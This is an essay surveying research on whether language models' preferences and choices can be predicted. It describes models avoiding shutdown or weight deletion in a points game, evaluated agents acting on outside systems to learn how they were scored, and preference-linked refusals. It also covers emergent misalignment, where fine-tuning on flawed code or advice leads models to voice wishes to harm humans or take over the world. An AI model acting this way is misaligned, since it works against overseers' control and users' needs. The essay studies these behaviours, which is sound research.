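The format of the question also affects how much a ranking means. If a model can't give a neutral reply, a slight lean or a position bias can look like a firm preference. Khan and colleagues (2025) warn that how researchers elicit preferences substantially affects what they measure.

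### Decisions under uncertainty

Real decisions often have uncertain outcomes, which makes coherence harder. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, tested coherence in medical diagnosis, using GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. For each patient, they asked the model for the probability of an illness and, separately, for a decision to diagnose it, rule it out or defer.

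They then worked out what costs would make the decisions rational. If the probability of illness is $p$, the expected costs are

$$\text{diagnose: } (1-p)\,c_{FP} \qquad \text{rule out: } p\,c_{FN} \qquad \text{defer: } c_D$$

where $c_{FP}$ is the cost of a false alarm, $c_{FN}$ the cost of missing an illness and $c_D$ the cost of deferring. Suppose these costs are 1, 4 and 0.5. A consistent decision-maker then rules the illness out when its probability is below 12.5 percent, diagnoses it above 50 percent and defers in between.

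The costs that best fitted a model's decisions reproduced 61 to 82 percent of them. The costs the models reported when asked reproduced only 24 to 60 percent. Yamin and colleagues call the consistency substantial but imperfect, while Wang and colleagues cite the same study as evidence of only moderate coherence. Either description could be fair, because the percentages have no baseline for comparison. In some settings the models deferred almost every time, so always guessing "defer" would have predicted those decisions very well without any knowledge of the costs.

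Predicting decisions after the prompt changes is a more demanding test of the fitted costs. Yamin and colleagues used them to predict how much a model's decisions would improve once the prompt included the true probability of illness. The predicted and actual improvements had a correlation of −0.26, so larger predicted improvements tended to go with smaller actual ones. Adding a probability to the prompt had changed the costs implied by the decisions, and the models acted as if deferring now had a higher cost. This happened even when the added probability was the model's own earlier estimate.

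Forecasts did better, with a correlation of 0.56, when the prompt told the model which costs to use. When the researchers re-estimated the costs from the decisions made after the change, the correlations rose to 0.75 for the probability prompts and 0.91 for the cost prompts. So the theory describes the new decisions well, but a forecaster wouldn't have had those decisions yet.

### What models say they value and what they advise

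*Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) compared models' stated values with the advice they picked. Ten models filled in a standard psychological questionnaire about ten values, including security, achievement and benevolence. They also answered multiple-choice questions based on 3,000 Reddit posts seeking advice. Each option expressed a different value.

The models' value profiles, based on their choices, correlated at 0.99 or higher for every pair of models, closer than their agreement on the questionnaire. The "divergent action" in the paper's subtitle is the gap between a model's questionnaire answers and its choices, which had an average correlation of only 0.32. People were only slightly more consistent, at 0.41.

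The near-perfect agreement probably owes as much to the options as to the models. Individual people differed widely, but the average choices of the 47 participants also correlated at 0.99 with those of the models. Some values may produce better advice in most of these situations, whoever is choosing. Averaging over thousands of questions also hides disagreement about individual ones. A survey of people could therefore have predicted the models' overall profile quite accurately, but not what a model would advise in a particular case. The models also did not carry out any of the advice.

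### When the model plays someone else

These studies mostly measure the Assistant, and a model may choose differently when it plays another character. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, fitted utilities to a model's choices between tasks, both as the Assistant and when instructed to play other characters. An evil character's utilities correlated with the Assistant's at −0.146.

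That is a very weak relationship, accounting for about 2 percent of the variation. A forecaster who knew only the Assistant's preferences could have predicted almost nothing about the evil character's, which were not just the Assistant's ranking in reverse. The effects of smaller changes to the character were much easier to predict. When the researchers told a model that it adored cheese, for instance, its choices shifted towards tasks about cheese.

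Gilg and colleagues also found a pattern in the activations that predicts how highly the Assistant ranks a task. In Gemma 3 27B, they added this pattern to the text of one task and subtracted it from the text of another. The model chose a given task about 99 percent of the time when they boosted it and about 1 percent of the time when they boosted the other task. The same pattern controlled the choices of the six other characters they tested. Its predictions for the evil character correlated only weakly with that character's utilities (0.243), though they were better than predictions based on the Assistant's ranking.

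This suggests that characters with different preferences can share some of the internal mechanisms for choosing. The result may not hold for larger models, because adding the pattern to Qwen 3.5 122B didn't control its choices in the same way. In a version of Qwen trained to be sadistic, the Assistant's pattern predicted essentially nothing.

The researchers also looked for a preference shared by all the characters, which one might expect if a single hidden agent were playing them all. They found no clear sign of one. This is some evidence against a hidden agent, but the tasks were ordinary, and an agent with strange aims might have had no reason to favour any of them.

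Instructions to play a character don't always produce the expected choice either. When Huang and colleagues told four models which value to look for, the models picked the matching advice 88.7 percent of the time on average. They did slightly worse when told to be a person who held that value. The largest drop in accuracy was 6.6 percent, for Gemini on one of the values.

### From preferences to advice, refusals and effort

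A preference measured in one situation is more useful to a forecaster if it predicts behaviour in others. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this at the UK AI Security Institute with five unnamed models. Part of their motivation was sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. A model can hardly sandbag for its own reasons unless its preferences affect what it does, but Slama and colleagues stress that they didn't measure sandbagging.

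The researchers first asked each model to choose between pairs drawn from 72 possible donation recipients, then to rank 36 of them directly. The two methods gave very similar orders, with rank correlations of 0.91 to 0.92. In separate conversations, a simulated user asked which of two recipients to donate to. The models' advice closely matched their stated preferences, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. When the user asked how to divide $100,000, the correlations were 0.80 to 0.91.

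The figures are impressive, but the advice question is very close to the preference question, since it offers the same pairs and changes only whose decision it is. The prompt also acknowledged that the decision was subjective, which Slama and colleagues say may have given the models implicit permission to use their own preferences. Dividing a sum of money is a somewhat stronger test because it has a different format.

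Models also refused more often to give donation advice about recipients they ranked lower. The correlations between the ranking and the number of attempts needed to get an answer ranged from 0.57 to 0.83. This consequence is less obvious because nobody had asked the models to express a preference by refusing. A user who saw only one refusal could not notice the pattern.

The models' preferences hardly affected how well they performed. Slama and colleagues gave them yes-or-no reading questions and said that correct answers would let the user donate prize money to a particular recipient. Two models did slightly better for recipients they preferred, one did slightly worse, and two showed no clear difference. Even in the model with the strongest link, accuracy rose only from 88.9 percent for its least preferred recipients to 89.5 percent for its most preferred. The researchers found no effect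 on longer web research and computer security tasks that used tools, but they compared only ten recipients on those tasks and say they could have missed a small effect.

They suggest that training to be helpful may suppress the preferences when a user needs a correct answer, or that the preferences may be shallow associations that affect rankings and little else. If helpfulness training is suppressing the preferences, they should affect performance more in a model with less of that training, or in a task that doesn't clearly help anyone. If they are shallow associations, they should have little effect in either case.

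*Value Leakage* (2026) did find that models' persistence in a task with tools depended on who would receive the donation. This may be compatible with the result from Slama and colleagues, who measured accuracy. A model could give up sooner for some recipients without its accuracy changing much, especially on tasks it usually solves quickly.

Offering a model an outcome it prefers as a reward seems to do little to improve its performance. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman measured their seven models' utilities, then tested whether the outcomes could motivate the models in a competition. Zhou and Ackerman found no reliable effect on performance, according to Wang and colleagues. So the rankings that predicted a model's next stated choice with 94 percent accuracy were of little use for predicting how well it would work.

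Preferences estimated from a model's answers can also fail to predict its choices in a game. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used models' answers to direct questions to estimate how much they cared about their own earnings, their partner's earnings, equality and the environment. It then used these estimates to predict the final round of several games, when a model has no later moves to plan for. The predictions were most consistently wrong about the model's own earnings. The size of the errors for the partner's earnings and the environment varied by game and model, so no single adjustment could correct the estimates in every case.

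## How choices shift when unfamiliar options are offered

A new option can upset a forecast even if the model never takes it, because its presence may change how the model chooses among the old ones. The usual standard of comparison is Luce's rule, named after the psychologist R. Duncan Luce. Each option $i$ has a fixed strength $v_i$, and the chooser picks it from a set $S$ with probability

$$P(i \mid S) = \frac{v_i}{\sum_{j\in S} v_j}$$

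Suppose a model picks tea 60 percent of the time and coffee 40 percent. If a new drink takes 20 percent and draws from both in proportion to their shares, tea falls to 48 percent and coffee to 32, so tea is still one and a half times as likely as coffee. Economists call this property independence of irrelevant alternatives. If it held, forecasters could measure the old options once and then estimate only the new option's share.

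The formula that turns a language model's scores into probabilities keeps the odds between the old options the same when a new one is added, as long as the old options' scores don't change. But an experimenter usually offers a new option by adding words to the prompt, and the model computes every score from the whole prompt, so the old scores may change too. Only an experiment can show whether the odds stay the same.

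### Copies and decoys

Luce's rule fails when options are near-duplicates. In an example from *RLHF and IIA* (2023), a model guesses a person's favourite pet, and "dog" and "cat" are equally likely. Under the rule, adding "feline" with the same strength cuts the probability of "dog" from a half to a third, although people like dogs as much as before. A rival theory, elimination by aspects, keeps "dog" at a half and splits the other half between "cat" and "feline".

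Decoys violate Luce's rule in a different way. If travelers are choosing between a cheap, basic hotel and an expensive, comfortable one, hardly anyone would book a third that costs more than the comfortable one and is less pleasant. But offering it can make the comfortable hotel look better and win it more guests. The rule doesn't allow this, because a new option can only take probability away from the old ones. Huber and colleagues devised the standard experiment in 1982, and *Instructed to Bias* (2023) adapted it for language models.

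The evidence for decoy effects in language models is mixed. In *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling* (2025), language models guided the route choices of simulated drivers. When a road was added that was plainly worse than one of the existing roads, few drivers took it, but more chose that existing road. In *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) found no such effect in a much larger, preregistered experiment.

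The researchers tested Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each listed option instead of writing text. Jev had to label messages, such as customers' questions to a bank. At first it was given only the right label and the most plausible wrong one, and then the researchers added a third. They focused on messages for which Jev had given both original labels a reasonable probability.

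Adding any kind of label changed the odds more than repeating the same request did. Even an irrelevant news topic, which received at most 0.1 percent of the probability, typically changed them by a factor of 1.2 to 1.3. A factor of 1.2 turns a 60/40 split into about 64/36 or 56/44. A new label that resembled the wrong answer took probability mainly from that answer, the opposite of a decoy effect. This is only a loose test of decoys, because a similar label isn't an inferior version of the original.

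The researchers also added paraphrases of the wrong label. The right label's average probability fell only from 65.6 to 64.0 percent, whereas Luce's rule predicted about 49 percent. The paraphrase received about a third of the two wrong labels' combined probability, whereas elimination by aspects predicted half. So a forecaster who knows that two options mean the same thing should expect them to take probability mostly from each other.

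An unrelated or similar label changed Jev's top answer for 14 to 16 percent of the closely contested bank messages, and a paraphrase changed it for 31 percent. Some of these changes would have happened anyway, because Jev's answers vary between identical requests.

Jev is not a typical language model, and the messages have right answers, so the experiment provides little direct evidence about preferences. In the same study, Rajput and colleagues ran a comparison closer to ordinary use. They listed the labels in a prompt for a small base model from the Qwen family and measured the probability it gave each label. Adding one label typically changed the odds by a factor of two to three. But this model got only 55 percent of the two-way contested choices right, so it may have had little ability to tell which label was better.

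Asking Jev a separate yes-or-no question about each label almost removed the effect of other labels, but the highest-scoring label was correct 8.7 percentage points less often. Rating options one at a time may therefore give stable scores that predict the model's choice from a list less well.

### New combinations of familiar features

An unfamiliar option may consist entirely of familiar features that used to appear in other combinations. *Deep Value Benchmark*, published in November 2025, tested this by showing models a user's earlier choices between AI tools and asking which of two new tools the user would pick. In the earlier choices, a value always came with the same superficial feature. The new choice separated them, as in this example about legal software:

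| | Tool 1 | Tool 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier choices (the user always picks Tool 1) | Avoids harm, adapts to the user | Corrects past errors, never adapts |
| New choice | Avoids harm, never adapts | Corrects past errors, adapts to the user |

A user who cares about avoiding harm would now pick Tool 1, and one who likes tools that adapt would pick Tool 2. The earlier choices fit both explanations equally well. Random guessing would pick the option that fits the underlying value half the time, but nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta picked it only 30 percent of the time on average, and every model was below 50 percent. Giving them 40 earlier choices instead of 5 made almost no difference. Telling them to follow the underlying value raised the rate to just 33 percent, and asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 25 percent.

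The low rate makes the models easier to forecast, although the researchers present it as a risk for people who delegate decisions to AI. Always guessing that a model will follow the superficial feature would be right 70 percent of the time. Using another model's answer as the guess would be only slightly more accurate, since pairs of models agreed 74 percent of the time. Guessing the superficial feature would not work for every value, since the models followed the user's value 51 percent of the time when that value was tradition.

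It is less clear that the models did badly. The researchers chose a worst case, in which the value and the feature always appeared together in the examples. Human volunteers correctly matched tools to values, but the researchers had told them which value the user held, so there is no human score for the task the models faced. The models were also predicting someone else's choice, and a model might follow style when guessing what a user wants but still follow values when choosing for itself.

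The design resembles the CoinRun experiment, in which the coin was always at the end of the level during training. Lauro Langosco and colleagues published the experiment in 2022 and called the result goal misgeneralisation, meaning that a program keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a different goal. Training changed the CoinRun program itself, whereas the models in the later study only read examples in a prompt.

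In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a compromise and a "reframed" option to 307 moral dilemmas that originally had two options each. The compromise kept an important aim from each side. The reframed option changed the terms of the conflict, for example by bringing in someone whose interests the original options had ignored. People wrote the new options for some dilemmas, and GPT-5 wrote them for the others. The table shows how often people and 15 models chose either of the new options.

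| Who chose | New options written by people | New options written by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 62% |
| Models | 41% | 82% |

Who wrote a new option hardly affected how often people chose it, but the models chose new options twice as often when GPT-5 had written them. The gap was about as large for open models as for GPT-5, so GPT-5's preference for its own writing can't be the whole explanation. The models may favour a style that is common in AI-written text. If so, an option can be new in content but familiar in wording, and the wording may largely determine how often models choose it. The study can't confirm this, because the options GPT-5 wrote and the other new options belonged to different dilemmas.

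Adding the options also changed which values the choices expressed. In dilemmas based on film plots, the share of choices expressing freedom fell by 4 to 8 percentage points in the seven models that Choi and colleagues report individually, but by less than 1 point among people. A ranking of values based on two-way choices would not have predicted that difference.

### Costs that only an AI could face

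Human text is a good guide to some choices. For *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, researchers asked GPT-5.4 and a broadly representative sample of Americans to choose between life stories. The model's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. The stories involved income, longevity and working conditions, which people have written about a great deal. People have written much less about trade-offs between points in a game and one's own computing power.

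In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) offered eight models trade-offs of this kind. The model is told to maximise its points, then picks 1, 2 or 3 and receives that many. In five versions of the game, picking 3 also brings a penalty: less computing power, the loss of recent capabilities, shutdown, human oversight, or a chance that the model's weights will be deleted. In a sixth version, picking 2 brings free time. The researchers varied the size of the penalty or benefit from 0 to 10 and asked each question 50 times at every level.

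A model that weighs points against a drawback should pick 3, the option with the drawback, less often as the drawback gets worse. Mikaelson and colleagues found a clear trade-off in 5 of the 48 combinations of model and version, one gradual and four with a sharp threshold. They classed 17 as weak and 26 as showing no trade-off, and concluded that current models lack unified preferences.

The paper's classification makes the models look less orderly than they were. To count as a clear trade-off, a model's rate had to move in the same direction at every step, and with 50 answers per level, a single stray answer could disqualify it. GPT-4o went from one extreme to the other as the risk of deletion rose, but its trade-off counts as weak because the rate moved irregularly. In 14 of the 26 combinations without a trade-off, the rate didn't change at all between levels, so the model was very easy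 to predict. A model that always picks 3 may just be following the instruction to maximise points.

The one gradual case, Gemini 2.5 Pro's response to losing capabilities, is also hard to interpret. The prompt described the scale for capability loss as running from no shutdown to the longest shutdown imaginable, apparently by mistake, so the model may have been responding to either capability loss or shutdown.

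Deletion had the clearest effect. The table shows the estimated deletion risk at which each responsive model was equally likely to pick 3 or avoid it, on a scale where 10 means certain deletion.

| Model | Level of risk |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.05 |
| GPT-4o | 3.89 |
| GPT-5 | 4.14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.50 |

The other three models, all older, showed no clear response. Someone familiar with stories about AIs that resist deletion could have predicted the direction of the effect in the five responsive models, but not that Opus 4.1 would give up the extra points at the slightest risk while Sonnet 4.5 would accept a risk of 40 percent. Even the result for one of these Claude models would have been little help in predicting the other's, since the two are at opposite ends of the table.

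Such stories are common, so deletion is not a very good example of an option that is rare in human text. Less computing power is probably a better example, and the models agreed less about it. Three of the eight responded strongly, at levels from 1.42 to 6.58, and GPT-5 hardly responded. This fits the idea that forecasts get worse as options become rarer in text, but two options and eight models are too few to establish it.

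The researchers also tested whether models avoided the penalties only to protect their future scores, by repeating the game with a message that this was the final round. That should have made the penalties matter less. Gemini 2.5 Pro hardly changed, and Sonnet 4.5 picked 3 even less often. GPT-5's response to losing capabilities stopped being statistically significant, which the researchers take as partial support for this explanation. But the estimated effect only shrank from −0.20 to −0.16, and the new test had a fifth as many answers, so the loss of significance may be due to the smaller sample.

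None of the models had to give anything up, and they may have treated the exercise as a game. The results are therefore better evidence of how models answer hypothetical questions than of what they would give up to avoid deletion.

### Options opened by tools

People often leave conversations, but an assistant normally has to answer every message. In *The LLM Has Left The Chat*, Ensign, Sleight and Fish (2025) gave models a way to leave. Depending on the version of the experiment, a model could use a tool that ended the conversation, write a special phrase, or answer a separate question about whether it wanted to leave. Three open models continued real conversations that users had held with other models.

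The models left 0.28 to 32 percent of the conversations, depending on the model and the method. Ensign and colleagues think the true range may be about 0.06 to 7 percent. Replies written by another model seemed to make leaving up to four times as common, though the researchers don't know why. About 22 percent of the apparent decisions to leave in answer to the separate question were false alarms.

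Models left conversations for some predictable reasons, such as abuse and harmful requests, and for some stranger ones. Some left when a user insisted on being the assistant, and a Qwen model left after a user correctly pointed out its mistake. An embarrassed person might also leave after being corrected, but to predict this, a forecaster would have had to choose that comparison over many others.

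Refusing a request is the closest familiar behaviour to leaving, but in a separate test with many more models, the refusal rate did not predict the leaving rate. Jailbreaks made two Qwen models refuse less often but tended to make them leave more often. So it may not be possible to predict how a model will use an exit, even from a good record of how it behaves without one.

More powerful tools give models far more options, but there is little evidence about how this changes their choices. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation acted on outside systems, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, judged in August that their main motive seemed to be understanding how the evaluation scored them. Someone who knew how much training rewards high scores might have guessed this motive, but this explanation came after the event and concerns a single incident. The free-time sessions with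 a command line show what models do with tools, but nobody had recorded forecasts for them. A better test would have forecasters write down what they expect a model to do, then give that model the same free time with and without a new tool.

### From one menu to another

Forecasters could also measure a model's preferences on some menus and use them to predict its choices on others. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, from July 2026, provides the data for a fairly exact test. Twelve models chose between investment portfolios, each with an expected return $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, both in percent. The researchers described each model's preferences with the formula

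$$V = \mu - \beta(\sigma^2+\mu^2)$$

where a larger $\beta$ means a stronger dislike of risk. A second number, $\kappa$, measures how decisively the model acts on a difference in value. The log-odds of choosing one portfolio over another are $\kappa$ times the difference in $V$.

All twelve models were risk-averse, but to different degrees. Suppose one portfolio offers a return of 6 percent with a standard deviation of 15, and another offers 12 percent with a standard deviation of 35. With the fitted values for Qwen3 8B ($\beta = 0.0031$, $\kappa = 0.311$), the formula gives a probability of about 69 percent that the model chooses the riskier portfolio. With those for Ministral 3 8B ($\beta = 0.0114$, $\kappa = 0.098$), it gives a probability of about 66 percent that the model chooses the safer one.

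For the seven open models, the formula accounted for 89 to 98 percent of the variation in log-odds across the menus used to fit it. Consistency between separate menus is better evidence that the preferences carry over to other menus. When a model favoured portfolio A over B and B over C, it also favoured A over C in 86 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the model, compared with 50 percent for random choices. So a model's rankings on some pairs predict its rankings on others very well, at least when the menus are similar.

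Adding a third portfolio made the odds much less reliable. It was worse than both of the others in return and risk, so it was irrelevant, but it was not a decoy of the kind that favours one option. The researchers gave each model an independence score, where 1 means that the odds between the original portfolios did not change. If $I$ is the score for a single comparison, the odds changed by a factor of

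$$\frac{2}{I}-1$$

Average scores ranged from 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.122 for Gemma 4 31B. In a single comparison, these scores would mean that the odds changed by factors of about 1.2 and 15, respectively. The researchers say that the models' ranking of the options still stayed fairly stable and that the changes matter mainly when a model is nearly indifferent. For example, if the odds of a choice fall from 1,000:1 to 67:1, the model still makes that choice almost every time.

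They link low scores to position bias, but decisiveness ($\kappa$) may be just as important, because the same change in relative value moves the odds more when $\kappa$ is large. Gemma 4 had the largest $\kappa$ of all twelve models and the lowest score, while Llama 3.1 8B had the smallest $\kappa$ and the highest score. Dividing the change in log-odds by $\kappa$ gives a rough estimate of how far the third portfolio shifted each model's relative values. The shift is equivalent to about 1.8 percentage points of return for Gemma and 4.1 for Llama. By this measure, Gemma's preferences were more stable than Llama's.

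The wording around the options can also change a choice. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) found that models were on average more than twice as likely to choose a premium product when the prompt suggested buying for pleasure as when it suggested a practical purpose. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), short persuasive messages shifted shopping agents' choices by between almost zero and more than 50 percentage points, compared with about 10 points for people. Preferences fitted to one set of prompts may therefore fail to predict choices among the same products in a different shop.

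The portfolio researchers also trained Llama 3.1 8B to have a chosen attitude to risk and tested it on menus not seen in training. They aimed for a $\beta$ of 0.0001 in one version and 0.0045 in another, and measured 0.000087 and 0.00456. Both targets lie just outside the 95 percent confidence intervals implied by the researchers' own standard errors, although the researchers report that both lie inside. The differences are too small to matter for most choices.

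The trained versions also seem to have become less sensitive to an irrelevant third portfolio. By the same rough conversion, adding it shifted the relative values of the other two by about 0.1 and 0.6 percentage points of return in the trained versions, down from 4.1 before training. This is the most successful forecast for new menus in any of these studies, but the new menus differed from the old ones only in their numbers. The experiment doesn't show whether a model trained to avoid risky portfolios would also avoid a risky job or medical treatment.

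## What happens when the training data are changed

When two finished models choose different numbers or airports, nobody can tell which of the many differences in their training was responsible. Experimenters can avoid this problem by training copies of one model on data that differ in a single known way and comparing their behaviour. This is the strongest test of whether choices can be predicted from training data. If they can, someone who knows what changed in the data should be able to predict how the behaviour will change, even in situations unrelated to the new examples.

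### Insecure code

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python help, each paired with code that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers on unrelated subjects and expressed a desire to harm humans or take over the world. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) points out that it differs from an ordinary jailbreak because the model can still refuse a direct request for something harmful.

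In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) repeated and extended the experiment at OpenAI. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, along with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. They trained a separate copy of GPT-4o on each set and asked it 44 new questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. A grading model counted answers that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

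Training the model on wrong answers from any one of the fields made it misaligned, while training it on correct answers to the same questions did not. For example, when a user needed money quickly, a copy trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones.

The size of the effect varies widely. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports misaligned answers to 26.8 percent of unrelated prompts after training on bad medical advice, 27.3 percent after bad sports advice and 34.5 percent after bad financial advice. Turner and colleagues reached 40 percent with a 14-billion-parameter model. In the OpenAI experiments, insecure code had less effect than bad advice, and mixing in correct answers weakened both effects. Mild misalignment appeared when 25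 percent of the health answers were wrong, but for code, 75 percent had to be wrong.

Researchers discovered the effect before they had explanations for it. Wang and colleagues call it surprising, as do Marks and colleagues, because a flawed program has no obvious connection to a wish to rule the world.

### Thirty-eight states

In a follow-up, researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds. Marks and colleagues report that it then said the United States has 38 states, which was true only from 1876 to 1889. The training had changed the model's answer to a factual question as well as its style, to fit a period that the bird names only hinted at. One such answer doesn't show how consistently the model kept to that period.

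The persona selection model explains both results by the kind of person who would write such examples. Someone who slips security flaws into other people's programs is more likely than most to be malicious, and someone who uses archaic bird names is more likely to live in the nineteenth century.

This explanation predicts the direction of the change much better than its size. Taken literally, the updating formula behind it predicts far too strong an effect. Suppose a malicious programmer is only 1 percent more likely than an honest one to write each of the 6,000 flawed answers. The odds that the Assistant is malicious then grow by a factor of $1.01^{6000}$, or about $10^{26}$, so it should be malicious almost always. In the experiments, most answers stayed harmless. The explanation can fit this result if the new character is malicious only now and then, but a forecaster would have to run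 the experiment to learn how often.

### A toxic persona

Wang and colleagues looked for this character inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activations into features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. Theirs had 2.1 million features. They picked the 1,000 whose activation had risen most after training on wrong answers, added each one to the activations of the original GPT-4o, and kept the ten with the strongest effect on misalignment.

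The strongest feature, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona", responds in ordinary text to quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding it made GPT-4o talk like a comic villain, and subtracting it from a misaligned copy removed much of the misbehaviour. Wang and colleagues could tell every misaligned model they examined from every aligned one by the change in this feature alone. Several of the other nine features respond to sarcasm, including long passages of deliberately terrible advice.

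Wang and colleagues also produced misalignment with reinforcement learning, by rewarding wrong answers. This method supplies no answers to copy, so it addresses the concern that the malice came from the earlier training answers, which a language model had written on instructions to be wrong. Some of the models trained this way mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their reasoning. A reward carries very little information, so the malicious character was probably already available in the network.

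Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for the source of such features. They identified features that control misalignment in four open models. Adding a single one to an aligned model made up to 62 percent of its answers misaligned. They then searched a million web documents for text that matched these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. This fits the idea that the character comes from human writing, but showing that the stories cause the misalignment would require training a model without them.

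The change also seems easy to undo. After 35 short training steps on secure code, the misaligned GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers. After the same amount of training on correct health advice, only 0.5 percent of its answers were misaligned. A hundred or so answers about health would be unlikely to remove a malicious system that the original training had built from nothing, so a better explanation is that the training switches the network between characters it already had. A forecast based on one batch of data can therefore fail because of a much smaller batch that comes later.

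### Out-of-tune recorder solos

The loss of safety training can't be the main cause of the misalignment. Wang and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests. It showed no general misalignment at first, but training it on wrong answers made it about as misaligned as the ordinary version became after the same training.

A more serious rival explanation is that any training that pushes a model far enough from its habits will disturb the Assistant and make some of its answers malicious. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on answers that expressed harmless but unpopular tastes in art, music and literature, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. The model became somewhat misaligned, while training on popular tastes had no such effect.

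*Position* (2026), a paper arguing that researchers too readily describe misalignment in human terms, gives this result the most emphasis. After training on unusual aesthetic preferences, 54 of 918 coherent answers (5.9 percent) were misaligned. After training on scatological preferences, 4.5 percent were. The paper compares these rates with the 4.0 percent that Kaczér and colleagues found after training on deliberately harmful code.

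The aesthetic model wrote 1,200 answers in total, so almost a quarter were too incoherent to count. This suggests that the training disturbed the model generally. Wang and colleagues saw something similar when a few steps of training on harmless human writing made GPT-4o slightly incoherent and slightly misaligned. But bad medical and financial advice produced misalignment rates several times higher than 5 percent. A reasonable guess is that disturbance accounts for a low rate of misalignment after almost any odd training, and that the implied character accounts for most of the rest. This is only a guess, because the studies used different models and questions.

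Defenders of the character explanation could say that people with perverse tastes sound like contrarians or trolls. Tan and colleagues make a similar suggestion, that the model perceives malign intent in the data. That may be right, but someone could say the same about almost any dataset after learning that it causes misalignment. A better test would be to rank several odd but harmless datasets in advance, once by how surprising they are to the model and once by how unpleasant their author seems to people, and then check which ranking predicts the misalignment.

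### The same answers to a different request

Betley and colleagues found that training on insecure code causes much less misalignment when the user in the examples asks for it for educational reasons. Two teams later turned this into a general method, inoculation prompting, and published it in October 2025. Tan and colleagues left the flawed code unchanged but put the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in front of every training example, as a system prompt (an instruction that comes before the conversation). When they removed the sentence after training, the model still wrote insecure code, but it was far less misaligned on other subjects. The same sentence also reduced misalignment from training on the unpopular tastes.

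A simpler experiment shows that the method can suppress one habit without removing another. Tan and colleagues trained a model on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Normally the model learned both habits. When every training example began with the prompt "You always speak in Spanish", it later answered in English but still often used capitals.

The meaning of the prompt matters. A prompt that described the flaws in the code prevented misalignment, while a similarly worded one that did not mention them failed to. In another experiment, Tan and colleagues taught a model that a character named Alice writes in capitals and another named Bob writes in Spanish. Prompts that relied on these associations worked as inoculation only after the model had learned them.

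Marks and colleagues explain the method by what each training example implies about the Assistant. If a user asks for insecure code, an honest programmer and a malicious one are about equally likely to write it, so the example is little evidence of which one the Assistant is. Tan and colleagues propose that the prompt makes the answers less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its behavior in other contexts. These explanations are hard to tell apart because a request that makes a bad answer acceptable usually also makes it less surprising.

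Either way, counting the content of the training data is not enough to predict the result. Both versions of the data contain exactly the same flawed programs. The inoculated version also describes the assistant as malicious and evil in every example, yet it produces the better-behaved model, so a count would, if anything, give the wrong prediction. A forecaster has to work out which lesson the model will learn when the examples fit several. The software choices in the *Deep Value Benchmark* created the same problem.

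*Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that inoculated models still gave misaligned answers under various system prompts, including benign ones. Tan and colleagues brought the misalignment back with "You write insecure code", a prompt that did not appear in training and contains no instruction to be malicious. They call this result mysterious, but *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) offers a partial explanation. Prompts that bring back more of the behaviour tend to put the network into a state closer to the one it was in during the inoculated training. Comparing these states predicts a prompt's effect better than comparing the wording does, so a forecaster who can examine the network's internal states has an advantage over one who can only read the prompts.

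### A love of cats passed on through numbers

In emergent misalignment, a careful reader could have noticed that the code was insecure. Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that a model can also pick up a preference from data in which a reader would see no sign of it, which they called subliminal learning. In one experiment, they told a "teacher" model that it loved cats and had it continue sequences of random numbers. They discarded any reply that contained anything but numbers and trained a "student" model on the rest. The student then named cats as its favourite animal far more often than it had before training.

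Cloud and colleagues found that the trait passed on through numbers mainly when both models came from the same base model. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) summarises their theoretical explanation, which depends on the two models sharing their starting weights. A simplified version takes only a few lines. Suppose the student has weights $\theta$ and the teacher has slightly different weights $\theta + \delta$, where the small change $\delta$ includes the love of cats. For any input $x$, let $J_x$ be the matrix that describes how the output changes with the weights. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about $J_x\delta$. If training reduces the squared difference between the outputs, one step of size $\eta$ changes the student's weights by

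$$\Delta\theta = \eta\, J_x^{\top} J_x\, \delta$$

The part of this change that points in the teacher's direction is proportional to

$$\delta^{\top}\Delta\theta = \eta\,\|J_x\delta\|^2 \ge 0$$

This can't be negative for any $x$. Training the student to copy the teacher's numbers therefore either moves it towards the teacher or brings it no closer, and the student may also pick up some of the teacher's preference for cats. If the student starts from unrelated weights, its own matrix replaces one of the two $J_x$ terms, and the result can be positive or negative.

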